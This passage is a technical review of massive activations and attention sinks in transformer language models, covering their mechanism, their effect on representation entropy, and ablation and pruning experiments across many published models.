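In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Shangwen Sun and colleagues, a different group from Mingjie Sun's, traced how the large values arise by comparing the residual stream with what each attention or feed-forward block adds to it. They found that one or two early feed-forward blocks add nearly the entire value. Before those blocks, the affected tokens have vectors of ordinary size.

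Once a block has written these very large values, they stay in the residual stream because later blocks only add to it. The middle blocks add values to the same channels, but these are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end of the network, one or more blocks add values of about the same size and the opposite sign, which brings the stream back to its normal range.

| Model | Layers | Blocks that write the values | Blocks that cancel them |
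|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | feed-forward, layer 2 | feed-forward, layer 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | feed-forward, layer 4 | feed-forward, layer 39; attention, layer 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | feed-forward, layers 4 and 5 | feed-forward, layer 27; attention, layer 28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | feed-forward, layer 7 | feed-forward, layers 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | feed-forward, layer 7 | attention, layer 40 |

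The entries for the two Llama models match the layers where Mingjie Sun and colleagues first saw massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise traces the activations to a single layer and relates them to that layer's normalization and weights. Their abrupt start rules out slow accumulation over many layers in these models.

### How a feed-forward block can produce such large values

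A feed-forward block reads a normalised vector with no very large entries relative to what it writes. To see how it can write values in the thousands, start with the gated block's output in one channel c:

y_c = Σᵢ D_cᵢ · SiLU(gᵢ·x) · (uᵢ·x)

Here x is the normalised input, gᵢ and uᵢ are the gate and up vectors of neuron i, and D_cᵢ is the entry of its output vector in channel c. For clearly positive inputs, SiLU changes almost nothing. For example, it turns 6 into 5.985. Shangwen Sun and colleagues observed that in Llama 2 7B the gate values of the affected tokens pass through SiLU almost unchanged, so they dropped the function:

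y_c ≈ Σᵢ D_cᵢ (gᵢ·x)(uᵢ·x) = xᵀ U_c x, with U_c = Σᵢ D_cᵢ gᵢuᵢᵀ

The output is now a quadratic form, a weighted sum of products of two input entries. Replacing U_c with the symmetric matrix S_c = (U_c + U_cᵀ)/2 leaves the result unchanged. A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular unit vectors sⱼ, its eigenvectors, each with a number λⱼ, its eigenvalue, such that

xᵀ S_c x = Σⱼ λⱼ (sⱼ·x)²

In ordinary channels, no eigenvalue stands out. In the massive channels, one is orders of magnitude larger than all the others, so a single term is enough:

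y_c ≈ λ (s·x)²

RMSNorm gives x a length of √d, if one folds its trained scales into the weight matrices. The projection s·x is therefore √d · cos θ, where θ is the angle between the input and the direction s. Hence

y_c ≈ λ · d · cos²θ

The preprint's last line gives λ√d cos θ instead. This appears to be a misprint, since it doesn't follow from the squared projection in the line above.

Llama 2 7B has d = 4,096. An input with a cosine of 0.9 to the direction s produces an output of about 3,318λ, and one with a cosine of 0.05 produces about 10λ. A vector in a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√d, or 0.016, and produces only about λ. The block therefore produces very large outputs only for inputs closely aligned with s, which explains why so few tokens have massive activations.

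The large eigenvalue comes from a few neurons that have extremely large output entries in the massive channels and nearly parallel gate and up vectors. If both vectors of a neuron point along s, so that gᵢ = a·s and uᵢ = b·s, the neuron contributes D_cᵢ · a · b · (s·x)², which is a constant times the squared projection of x onto s. Such a neuron can write to several channels at once. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that all massive channels in the model share almost the same direction s. An input that triggers one channel therefore triggers the others, in a ratio set by their eigenvalues. This fits the nearly fixed ratio of 1.7 between the two channels in Llama 2 7B.

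### Does one channel trigger the amplifier?

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, object to dropping SiLU. They checked six models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families and found the approximation roughly valid in only one. They also propose a simpler trigger for massive activations, which is a sufficiently large value in a single channel of the vector that enters the feed-forward block. The channel's position is fixed for each model. In some models the value has to be strongly negative instead.

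In Llama 3.2 1B, this channel is number 894. Mao and colleagues gave the model sequences of five random tokens. In one sequence, the first token had a value of 8.8 in channel 894 and values smaller than 2 in magnitude in every other channel. The four later tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in channel 894, and none of them developed massive activations.

To test whether channel 894 was responsible, researchers fed the block artificial vectors with random entries, a few of them large. The output had massive activations when they moved the largest entry to channel 894, but not when they moved it to channel 0 or 1742. Drawing the entries from a distribution with larger extremes raised the largest output from about 40 to about 400.

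In their derivation, the value z in the gating channel grows while everything else stays fixed. The gate result of neuron i then approaches gᵢz and its up result approaches uᵢz, where gᵢ and uᵢ now stand for the neuron's weights on that channel. If gᵢ is positive and z is large, SiLU passes the gate value through, and the neuron's activation grows like gᵢuᵢz². If gᵢ is negative, SiLU pushes the gate value towards zero, and the neuron's activation also approaches zero. The output is again quadratic in z, but only the neurons with positive gᵢ contribute to it.

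In Llama 3.2 1B, neuron 1417 dominates this sum. Mao and colleagues weighted each neuron's coefficient by the length of its output vector, and this neuron accounted for 99.98% of the squared total. The block's output for a strongly triggered token is therefore almost a multiple of neuron 1417's output vector, which contains the pattern of the massive activations.

The two accounts are closer than the objection suggests. Both give quadratic growth and a fixed output pattern, and a single channel is a direction along one coordinate axis. They disagree about whether the trigger is generally a single channel and whether SiLU can be left out. The formal result of Mao and colleagues describes the limit of very large z, and 8.8 is not obviously large enough. Their experiment with artificial vectors covers realistic magnitudes, but the network itself would not produce those vectors.

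### Why the first token

An amplifier only works on inputs that point in a particular direction. Shangwen Sun and colleagues tested nearly every vocabulary entry of seven models in first position. In each model, at least 98% of the tokens developed massive activations, including 31,887 of 32,000 in Llama 2 7B. Most exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed from their random starting values, presumably because they seldom occurred in training. The tokens that developed massive activations in first position rarely did so later in a text.

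The first token can attend only to itself. Softmax over a single score gives a weight of exactly one, so each head passes on the token's own value vector. The attention block therefore multiplies the token's normalised vector by one fixed matrix, and the rest of the prompt has no influence. According to Shangwen Sun and colleagues, this matrix steers first tokens towards the trigger direction.

That explains why a given token always behaves the same way in first position. It doesn't explain why tens of thousands of different tokens all end up near the same direction, since a fixed matrix normally turns different inputs into different outputs. Training must have shaped the early weights to do this, but tracing a finished model doesn't show how.

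Periods and newlines seem to develop very large values in much the same way as the first token. Their embeddings are nearly parallel to the trained scales of RMSNorm, so they come out of the normalization unusually large. In the early layers, many heads then attend from such a token mostly to itself, much as a first token can attend only to itself. This doesn't explain why only the first period or newline is affected in Llama 2 7B, since a delimiter that attended to itself regardless of context should be amplified every time.

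### What the next block receives

RMSNorm shrinks large values in the residual stream before they reach the next block. For example, a vector with two channels at 1,000 and the other 4,094 at 1 has a length of about 1,416. RMSNorm multiplies the vector by √d, where d is the number of channels, and divides it by its length. Here √d is 64, so the two large entries become about 45 and the others about 0.045. No entry can be larger than √d after this step.

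The large entries are still 1,000 times the size of the small ones, but the small ones are now negligible in absolute terms. The block effectively receives a vector with two nonzero entries out of 4,096, so the vector's participation ratio, which measures the effective number of large entries, is about 2.

All tokens with these large entries now look alike. Suppose a second token has the same two large values as the first, but its other 4,094 values are negated. The cosine between the two vectors would be −1 without the large values, but is about 0.996 with them. Nearly everything that distinguished the tokens is still in the residual stream, but it barely affects the block's input. In Llama 2 7B, Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that the vectors of different affected tokens varied before the early feed-forward block but had cosine similarities close to 1 after it.

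This also explains why the exact size of the values matters so little to the next block. If both entries were 10,000 instead of 1,000, RMSNorm would still turn them into about 45. RMSNorm does preserve the ratio between the massive channels, which the amplifier keeps nearly constant.

### From a fixed vector to an attention sink

In the example above, only two entries of the normalised vector count, so the key that an attention head computes from it is approximately

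k_sink ≈ 45 · (w_a + w_b)

where w_a and w_b are the key matrix's weights for the two massive channels a and b. The result depends on the weights and hardly at all on the token. Each head therefore has a fixed key at its disposal in every text that contains an affected token.

Training can make use of that key. If the queries of a head all have a component in the direction of k_sink, the sink gets a high score whatever the current token is. The size of the gap determines how strong the sink is. If its score exceeds n other scores by Δ, and those are all equal, its attention weight is

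a_sink = 1 / (1 + n·e^(−Δ))

If 100 other tokens have equal attention scores, a sink token whose score is 4 higher gets 35% of the attention, and one whose score is 8 higher gets 97%. A head can still attend elsewhere when a query matches another key closely enough to overcome this gap.

Not all heads do this. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that the keys of affected tokens usually lie in a subspace of just one or two dimensions, compared with a head size of 128 in Llama 2 7B. In sink heads, ordinary queries lie closer to these keys than to the keys of other tokens, while in the remaining heads they are about equally far from both. They illustrate this with plots of one head of each kind, but the plots are only suggestive because the two-dimensional projection distorts distances. Their description also leaves out the position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by token position and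 so makes the score vary somewhat with the distance between tokens.

The value vectors are nearly fixed for the same reason as the keys. Mingjie Sun and colleagues split the attention output in Llama 2 7B into the part from tokens with massive activations and the part from all other tokens. The part from tokens with massive activations was almost identical for every receiving token and similar across prompts. In effect, the sink adds a constant vector to the output. Researchers disagree about why a model would benefit from this. Retrained models can also form sinks without massive activations, so massive activations are only one of several ways that sinks form.

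Sinks also vary more than the large values that cause them. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared the prompts that produced the strongest and weakest sinks in a set of 20,000. In Pythia 410M, sinks in the middle and late layers differed considerably between the two groups, while attention in the early layers spread over the context to about the same degree in both. A large fixed key makes a sink available, but the text influences how much attention a head gives it.

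### One large token and the compression of a whole text

Massive activations also change how a text's token vectors look as a set. Earlier researchers had observed a "compression valley", a stretch of middle layers where the token vectors seem to occupy far fewer directions than in the early and late layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a single token vector, if large enough, causes this.

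Put the vectors of all T tokens into a matrix X, one per row. Its largest singular value, σ₁, measures how much of the set lies along a single direction: σ₁² is the largest sum of squared projections that any unit vector can achieve. The other singular values do the same for further, perpendicular directions. Dividing each σⱼ² by their total gives shares pⱼ that add up to one, and the entropy of these shares is

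H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

H is zero if all tokens lie along one line and high if they spread evenly over many directions.

Let M be the squared length of the first token and R the sum of the squared lengths of all others. To get a lower bound for σ₁², it is enough to try one direction, and the obvious candidate is that of the first token. Its own squared projection is M. Every other token xᵢ contributes ‖xᵢ‖² cos²θᵢ, where θᵢ is its angle to the first token. Writing the sum of these contributions as αR, with α between 0 and 1, gives

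σ₁² ≥ M + αR

The total of all squared singular values is M + R, so the share of the largest satisfies

p₁ ≥ (c + α) / (c + 1), with c = M/R

As c grows, this share approaches one and the entropy approaches zero, regardless of how the other tokens are arranged.

For example, if one of 100 mutually perpendicular tokens has length 1,000 and the other 99 each have length 10, then M is 1,000,000, R is 9,900 and α is 0. One direction holds 99% of the squared magnitude, and the entropy is 0.10 nats. If all 100 tokens had the same length, the entropy would be 4.6 nats.

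Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured token vector lengths, entropy and sinks in six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, using about 7,500 school mathematics problems. They measured sinks as the share of heads in a layer that give the first token at least 30% of their attention on average. In the layers where the first token's length jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, entropy fell sharply and this share rose to nearly one. Layer-to-layer changes in length and entropy had a mean correlation of −0.9, compared with only 0.58 for length and sinks, even with sinks measured one layer later.

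Within each model, the jump always came at the same depth, such as layer 5 in Pythia 410M. In that model, the bound was loose in the early layers but almost exact in the middle layers, where the first token's length therefore accounts for nearly all of the measured compression. In checkpoints from its training run, all three patterns were present by step 1,000 of 143,000. Models with 70 to 120 billion parameters behaved similarly, although those measurements used a single prompt.

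Deleting the feed-forward output that creates the large values prevented the compression in the models tested, but its effect on attention sinks varied by model. This is consistent with the mathematics, which relates entropy to the length of the first token's vector and does not involve attention.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret the low entropy as the model compressing information and discarding redundancy, but the bound doesn't establish that. In the example, leaving out the first token brings the entropy back to 4.6 nats, so that token doesn't make the other 99 vectors any less varied. Each block's input also passes through RMSNorm, which gives all token vectors the same length. Applying RMSNorm to the 100 perpendicular vectors also brings the entropy back to 4.6 nats. The residual stream is compressed, but this need not involve any loss of information about the text.

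They support their interpretation with classifiers trained on the vectors at each layer. The classifiers worked best at 25% to 75% of the network's depth, roughly where entropy is lowest. However, many other things change with depth, so the comparison doesn't isolate the large token's contribution.

Towards the end of the network, the vectors for ordinary tokens grow longer, while the first token's vector stops growing or shrinks. The ratio of the first token's length to theirs falls from more than 1,000 to less than 10, and entropy rises again. Attention also changes, with many heads in the last layers attending sharply to the current or preceding token, especially in models that encode position by rotation.

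Gemma 7B gets its low entropy in a different way. All of its tokens start with very long vectors, and the early layers shorten every vector except the first token's. The other vectors grow again in the late layers. The first token dominates the middle layers without a sudden increase in its own length, because the entropy depends only on its length relative to the others.

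## Removing parts from a trained model

Massive activations are rare and nearly constant, and they give attention heads a fixed key to attend to by default. One way to test whether a model needs them is to remove them from the trained model and measure how much worse it performs. Researchers have done this with single activations and single weights, and with much larger parts such as attention heads, experts and whole layers.

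### Zero-ablation, mean-ablation and pruning

Zero-ablation sets an activation to zero while the network runs. The weights and earlier computations stay the same, and later computations use the altered state. Researchers can restrict the change to selected tokens.

Mean-ablation instead gives the activation its average value over many texts. An activation a on a particular input is the sum of its average ā and a deviation:

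a = ā + (a − ā)

Zero-ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero, while mean-ablation sets it to its average and so removes only the variation around that average. A neuron whose activation always lies between 4.9 and 5.1 could be vital to the model, but mean-ablating it would do no harm because later layers would receive almost the same value as before.

Pruning sets weights to zero or deletes a whole component, so it affects every token the model processes. Pruning the weight that connects a neuron to one channel stops the neuron from writing to that channel but leaves its other outputs unchanged.

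None of these methods retrains the model. Most experiments include a control, in which researchers remove the same number of other parts.

### Setting massive activations to zero or to their mean

Mingjie Sun and colleagues compared zero-ablation and mean-ablation of massive activations in Llama 2 7B and 13B, with means taken from 100 sequences of a separate dataset. They changed the activations once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the network run normally. In the 7B model, this changed at most four numbers.

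| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity, WikiText | Perplexity, C4 | Perplexity, PG-19 | Mean accuracy, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| Llama 2 7B | set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| Llama 2 7B | set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
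| Llama 2 13B | set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

Without its massive activations, neither model does better than random guessing, which would score about 40% on these tests. Replacing the activations with their averages instead leaves both models working as well as before.

Mingjie Sun and colleagues concluded that massive activations act as biases. A bias is a number that a network adds whatever the input is, like b in y = Wx + b. Averages from other texts are a good substitute for the massive activations, so only the constant part matters. The model collapses when they are set to zero, so it depends heavily on that constant. The researchers suggest that models store it on the first token because every text has one, and on delimiters because they carry little meaning that could be lost.

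I think the contrast supports the bias interpretation, but less clearly than the table suggests. RMSNorm removes a vector's overall scale, so later blocks could hardly respond if the large values all rose or fell together. Most of their variation in Llama 2 7B seems to be of that kind, so replacing them with their means was unlikely to do harm.

Zero-ablation also rescales the rest of the vector, in addition to deleting a constant. In the earlier example of a vector with two channels at 1,000 and the rest at 1, RMSNorm shrinks the small entries to about 0.045. Once the two large entries are set to zero, the small ones come out at about 1, or 22 times larger. Later blocks then lose the constant and also receive first-token content that is normally scaled down to almost nothing. Either change could cause the collapse.

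The control doesn't settle this. Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero had no effect, but those values were close to the median magnitude of 0.2, so the change was thousands of times smaller.

### Many models barely change

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on a much wider range of models. They examined 18 and found massive activations in all but one, OLMo 2 7B. They computed separate means for first tokens and later tokens because the values differ greatly in size between the two. Unlike Mingjie Sun and colleagues, they began each text with the special starting marker that is standard for most models.

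| Model | WikiText perplexity, original | With massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo 7B (July 2024) | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 102 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
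| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |

In the three remaining models, GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B, perplexity changed by no more than 0.5%. Overall on this dataset, six models collapsed, three became about 10 to 25 times worse, and eight changed little. Some of those eight were affected more on books, where the perplexity of Gemma 3 1B rose from 16.6 to 21.0. Mean-ablation was nearly harmless throughout.

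The size of a model's massive activations is a poor guide to their importance. In the Gemma 3 models, activations exceed 65,504, the largest number that a common 16-bit format can hold, yet removing the massive activations from Gemma 3 12B does little harm in this test. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would collapse after removal. They noticed that removal tended to do slightly more damage where the values rise abruptly, stay level and then fall abruptly, as in Llama 2 7B, though Gemma 7B is an exception.

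This tendency may come partly from the test itself, which changes the values only where they first appear. In Llama 2 7B, a single block writes almost the whole amount, so the test removes nearly all of it. In Falcon 2 11B, the values grow in several steps, and later blocks may write them again. If the change does no harm in such a model, the large values may not matter, or later blocks may have restored most of them.

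Even so, the results rule out the general claim that massive activations are indispensable biases. That claim came from two closely related models.

### Does weakening them help?

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that reducing the influence of massive activations improves models. Its method, WeMask, modifies the token that carries these activations, usually the first. In the layers after they appear, WeMask selects the channels with the largest learned scales in the RMSNorm before attention and sets those channels to zero in the token's input to the attention block.

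The main experiments used Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned to follow instructions. The table gives the average score on five tests, first with the mask added after fine-tuning and then with it present during fine-tuning.

| Share of channels masked | Mask added afterwards | Mask present during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.43 | 64.43 |
| 10% | 64.91 | 64.92 |
| 30% | 64.88 | 64.73 |
| 50% | 64.74 | 64.76 |
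| 70% | 64.63 | 64.88 |
| 100% | 37.89 | 62.24 |

The gains are at most half a point. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the mask after fine-tuning slightly lowered the score on all five tests, which doesn't fit the paper's claim of consistent improvement. The biggest gain was on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. Masking all channels in a single layer raised that score from 66.2 to 79.8.

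WeMask also probably doesn't weaken the massive values much. Masking the channels with the largest activations instead cut accuracy on PIQA from 80.3% to 49.2%, which is chance level. WeMask can remove 70% of the channels without such a collapse, so the massive ones are probably among the 30% it keeps, which have the smallest trained scales. If so, the method mostly removes other parts of the token's vector, and its success is compatible with the collapse that Mingjie Sun and colleagues saw.

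### Single weights that ruin a model

The large values come from a few neurons with extreme output weights. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that deleting just one of these weights, which they call a super weight, can wreck a model.

If a neuron's activation and one of its output weights are both extreme, their product dominates the output channel it is added to. Yu and colleagues therefore run a single text through the model and look for a layer where one neuron's activation and one output channel both spike. The weight connecting them is the candidate super weight. They delete it and repeat the search until the large outputs are mostly gone. Most of the models they examined had three or fewer super weights, and Phi-3-mini had the most, with six.

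In three models, the super weight writes to a channel where Mingjie Sun and colleagues had earlier found massive activations. This is channel 2533 in Llama 2 7B, channel 4743 in Llama 2 13B, and channel 2070 in Mistral-7B.

The detailed tests used the original Llama 7B, which has one super weight.

| Change to Llama 7B | Mean accuracy, seven tests | WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
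| Super weight deleted | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights deleted | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight deleted, massive activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Guessing would give about 29%. Some of the 7,000 weights removed in the control are larger than the super weight, so neither the size nor the number of weights removed explains the damage. Without the super weight, the model shifts its predictions towards common function words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", it normally assigns "cold" a probability of 81.4%. After the super weight is removed, its top choice is "the", at 9.0%.

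To test whether the damage comes only from the lost massive activation, Yu and colleagues put the activation back by hand (last row of the table) and recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. Two of the seven restored scores match the original model's to the second decimal, which may be a copying error. Without those two tests, the recovery is about 31%. Perplexity stays very high even with the activation restored. A weight acts on every token, so deleting it presumably also disturbs tokens without massive activations.

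*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) replicated the main finding by deleting super weights at the published positions in five models.

| Model | Weights deleted | WikiText-2 perplexity | Accuracy on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
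| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

With parts removed, OLMo-7B still does fairly well on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing scores about 25%. It does so even though its perplexity is thousands of times higher than the intact model's, because picking the most likely of four answers is much easier than predicting text.

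Subramanian and colleagues also report that deletion did nothing in five further models, and conclude that the effect isn't universal. I don't think this follows, because in those models they deleted the two largest weights instead of searching for activation spikes, and Yu and colleagues had already shown that large weights are usually expendable. The five models may or may not have super weights.

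### Experts that a model can't lose

In mixture-of-experts models, researchers can remove a larger unit, the expert. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for "super experts", whose outputs contain extreme values in the layers where massive activations form. A super expert's largest output had to be in the top 0.5% of all experts and more than a tenth of the overall maximum.

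The researchers then made the model skip these experts whenever the router selected them. The math scores in the table are from GSM8K, a set of school problems, except for DeepSeek-R1, which was tested on the harder MATH-500.

| Model | Super experts | Perplexity | Math score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 8.70 → 59.86 | 89.6 → 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 6.31 → 10.75 | 37.8 → 9.8 |
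| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 3.84 → 6.23 | 57.3 → 24.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 3.33 → 5.18 | 97.6 → 4.0 |

Removing the same number of randomly chosen experts changed almost nothing, even when they came from the same layers, so the early layers are not simply fragile.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router sends the first token very strongly to the three super experts, in successive early layers. Removing all three eliminated the massive activations and cut attention to the first token by about 90%. The super experts are thus the mixture-of-experts counterpart of the early block that produces the massive activations in Llama 2 7B. Removing them partly repeats the experiment of setting massive activations to zero, but it also removes whatever else these experts do for other tokens.

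The damaged DeepSeek-R1 has a perplexity of 5.18, which isn't bad, yet it solves almost no problems and scores zero on competition mathematics and coding. Su and colleagues found that it repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. Perplexity tests can't reveal this well because they always supply the correct preceding text, whereas a model writing its own solution has to continue from its own mistakes. If every token had a 0.1% chance of starting a loop, a 5,000-token solution would have less than a 1% chance of avoiding one.

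### Retrieval heads

Attention heads also differ greatly in importance, but their importance depends on the task. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied how models find a fact in a long text. They hid a sentence in 1,000 to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked a question whose answer appeared only in that sentence.

Wu and colleagues gave each head a retrieval score, the fraction of the hidden sentence's tokens that the head copies. A head copies a token if it attends most strongly to that token in the hidden sentence while the model is writing the same token. The researchers averaged the scores over about 600 trials per model and classed heads that averaged above 0.1 as retrieval heads. These made up about 3% to 6% of all heads in every model, while 45% to 73% of heads scored zero.

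The selection depends only on where heads attend, so masking the selected heads is an independent test of whether they matter. Masking the top 50 heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score below 50 out of 100 on new hidden sentences. Masking 50 random heads lowered scores much less.

The models still wrote fluently after retrieval heads were masked. In one test, a sentence hidden in the input said that the best thing for visitors to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park in sunny weather. With some of the retrieval heads masked, the model's answer included the sandwich but not the park. With all of them masked, the model recommended the Golden Gate Bridge, which the hidden sentence didn't mention.

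In Mistral-7B-Instruct, masking retrieval heads also made the model worse at answering questions about recent news articles and at step-by-step reasoning, which requires it to keep referring back to the question and its own earlier steps. Masking made little difference when the model had to answer immediately, presumably from knowledge stored in its weights. Someone testing the model without long texts or written reasoning could easily have concluded that these heads were useless.

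When a model made up an answer, its retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token, which acts as an attention sink. This fits the idea that a head attends to the sink when it finds nothing relevant, but doesn't prove it.

*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses masking to create training data. It collects answers from a model with and without its retrieval heads, then trains the intact model to prefer the answers it gave with them. The paper reports better performance on long texts and presents this as further confirmation that the heads matter. The evidence is indirect, since learning to avoid other kinds of bad answers might also help.

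### Skipping whole layers

Removing a single weight can break Llama 7B, but a model often still works without an entire middle layer, which in Llama 7B holds about 200 million weights. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers from trained models and swapped neighbouring ones. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. Changes near the beginning and end of the network did the most damage.

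The residual stream makes it possible to remove layers from a trained model, because skipping a layer removes only one term from a long sum, and later layers still receive the rest. Early layers are different, partly because some of them produce the massive activations. Skipping layer 2 of Llama 2 7B would remove nearly all of that model's massive activations.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2. They found that layers in the second half of the network add much less to the residual stream, relative to its existing content, than layers in the first half. Skipping a second-half layer also had much less effect on later computation and on the predictions. They suspect that deeper models mostly spread the same kind of computation over more layers.

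A model that loses 5% of its accuracy when any one of 20 layers is removed may still fail completely when all 20 are removed, so such results don't mean that half of a model is unnecessary.

### How removal misleads

Removing a part can put the network into a state that never occurred in training, and the damage then exaggerates the part's importance. In the WeMask experiments, masking the first token's entire attention input after fine-tuning lowered performance by 26.5 points. When the same mask was in place during fine-tuning, the drop was only 2.2 points. Most of the original drop therefore came from the network not having been trained with the mask, and more training might have reduced the remaining drop.

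Mean-ablation reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. If a neuron's activation is 0 on half of all tokens and 10 on the other half, its average is 5, a value it never takes.

Other parts can also compensate for a removal, which makes the missing part look less important than it was. Suppose one head adds 3 to the score of the correct word, and a later head adds 1. If the later head adds 3 when the first is removed, the total falls only from 4 to 3, so the measured effect is 1 even though the first head normally contributed 3. RMSNorm can have a similar effect, because it scales up what remains of a vector after part of it is removed. Wu and colleagues saw partial compensation among retrieval heads, where the weaker ones still recovered fragments of the hidden sentence after the strongest were removed.

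Redundancy hides a part's role even if the remaining parts don't change their behavior after it is deleted. If two neurons supply the same information and either is enough, deleting one has no effect, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Testing pairs would catch this case, but a layer with 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs, and the duplicates may be in different layers.

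If removing a part makes a trained model collapse, that model depends on the part, at least in its current state, but predicting text may not require such a part. Removing OLMo 7B's massive activations raises its perplexity from 7.14 to 15,550, while OLMo 2 7B has no massive activations and reaches a perplexity of 5.76 on the same dataset. Perplexities aren't strictly comparable between the two models if they split text into tokens differently, but OLMo 2 7B is clearly a working language model.

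## Retraining with a changed design to find what the concentration is for

OLMo 7B and OLMo 2 7B differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which design choice lets a model work without massive activations. Researchers have therefore trained models that differ in one choice at a time, mostly to decide between explanations of what attention sinks and massive activations are for.

### What they might be for

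The oldest explanation is that a sink lets an attention head do nothing, even though its softmax weights must sum to one. Suppose the sink has a score of 8 and 99 other tokens have scores of 0. The sink then gets 96.8% of the attention, and if its value vector is near zero, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. If one of the other tokens matches the query and scores 12 instead of 0, it gets about 98% of the attention, and the head passes on that token's value almost in full.

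Sinks tend to have small value vectors. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token in Llama 3 8B has much shorter keys and values than other tokens, even though its vector in the residual stream is far longer. Its short key still gets a high score because the angle between it and most queries is small.

A sink with a zero value vector is mathematically the same as a gate. Let s₀ be its score, let s₁ to sₙ be the scores of the other tokens, and let Z = Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) be the sum over those other tokens. The head's output is

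Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) vⱼ / (exp(s₀) + Z) = g · Σⱼ (exp(sⱼ) / Z) vⱼ

with g = Z / (exp(s₀) + Z) = σ(log Z − s₀), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function. The sum on the right is what the head would output if the sink didn't exist, and g scales it by a number between 0 and 1. In the example, g is 0.032. Because the scores depend on the query, g can differ for every token and every head.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks prevent over-mixing. Attention adds information from other tokens to each token's vector, and after many layers the vectors could become too similar to tell apart. As a simplified example, suppose each layer adds w times the average of all token vectors to every token's vector. The differences between the vectors stay the same, but the average grows by a factor of 1 + w per layer. With w = 1, the average is 1,024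 times as large after ten layers, which makes it much larger than the differences. With w = 0.032, it grows by only 37%.

Shangwen Sun and colleagues propose that sinks bias some heads towards nearby words, because the sink heads they examined attend mostly to tokens close to the current one. The formula above complicates this idea, since a sink with a zero value scales down near and distant tokens equally. Sinks could still shift the attention block as a whole towards nearby text if they reduce the output of heads that attend to distant tokens more than that of other heads.

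They explain massive activations separately, as implicit parameters. RMSNorm turns every token that carries them into nearly the same vector, so later blocks can use this vector like a set of trained constants. This extends the earlier idea that massive activations are biases. Gu and colleagues similarly describe the sink as a key bias, a fixed key that collects surplus attention and contributes little through its value.

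*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) mentions another interpretation, in which the sink stores information for the model to use later. The first token can't store information about the rest of the text, because it can't attend to anything after it. But a period or newline could hold information about the words before it.

### When sinks appear during training

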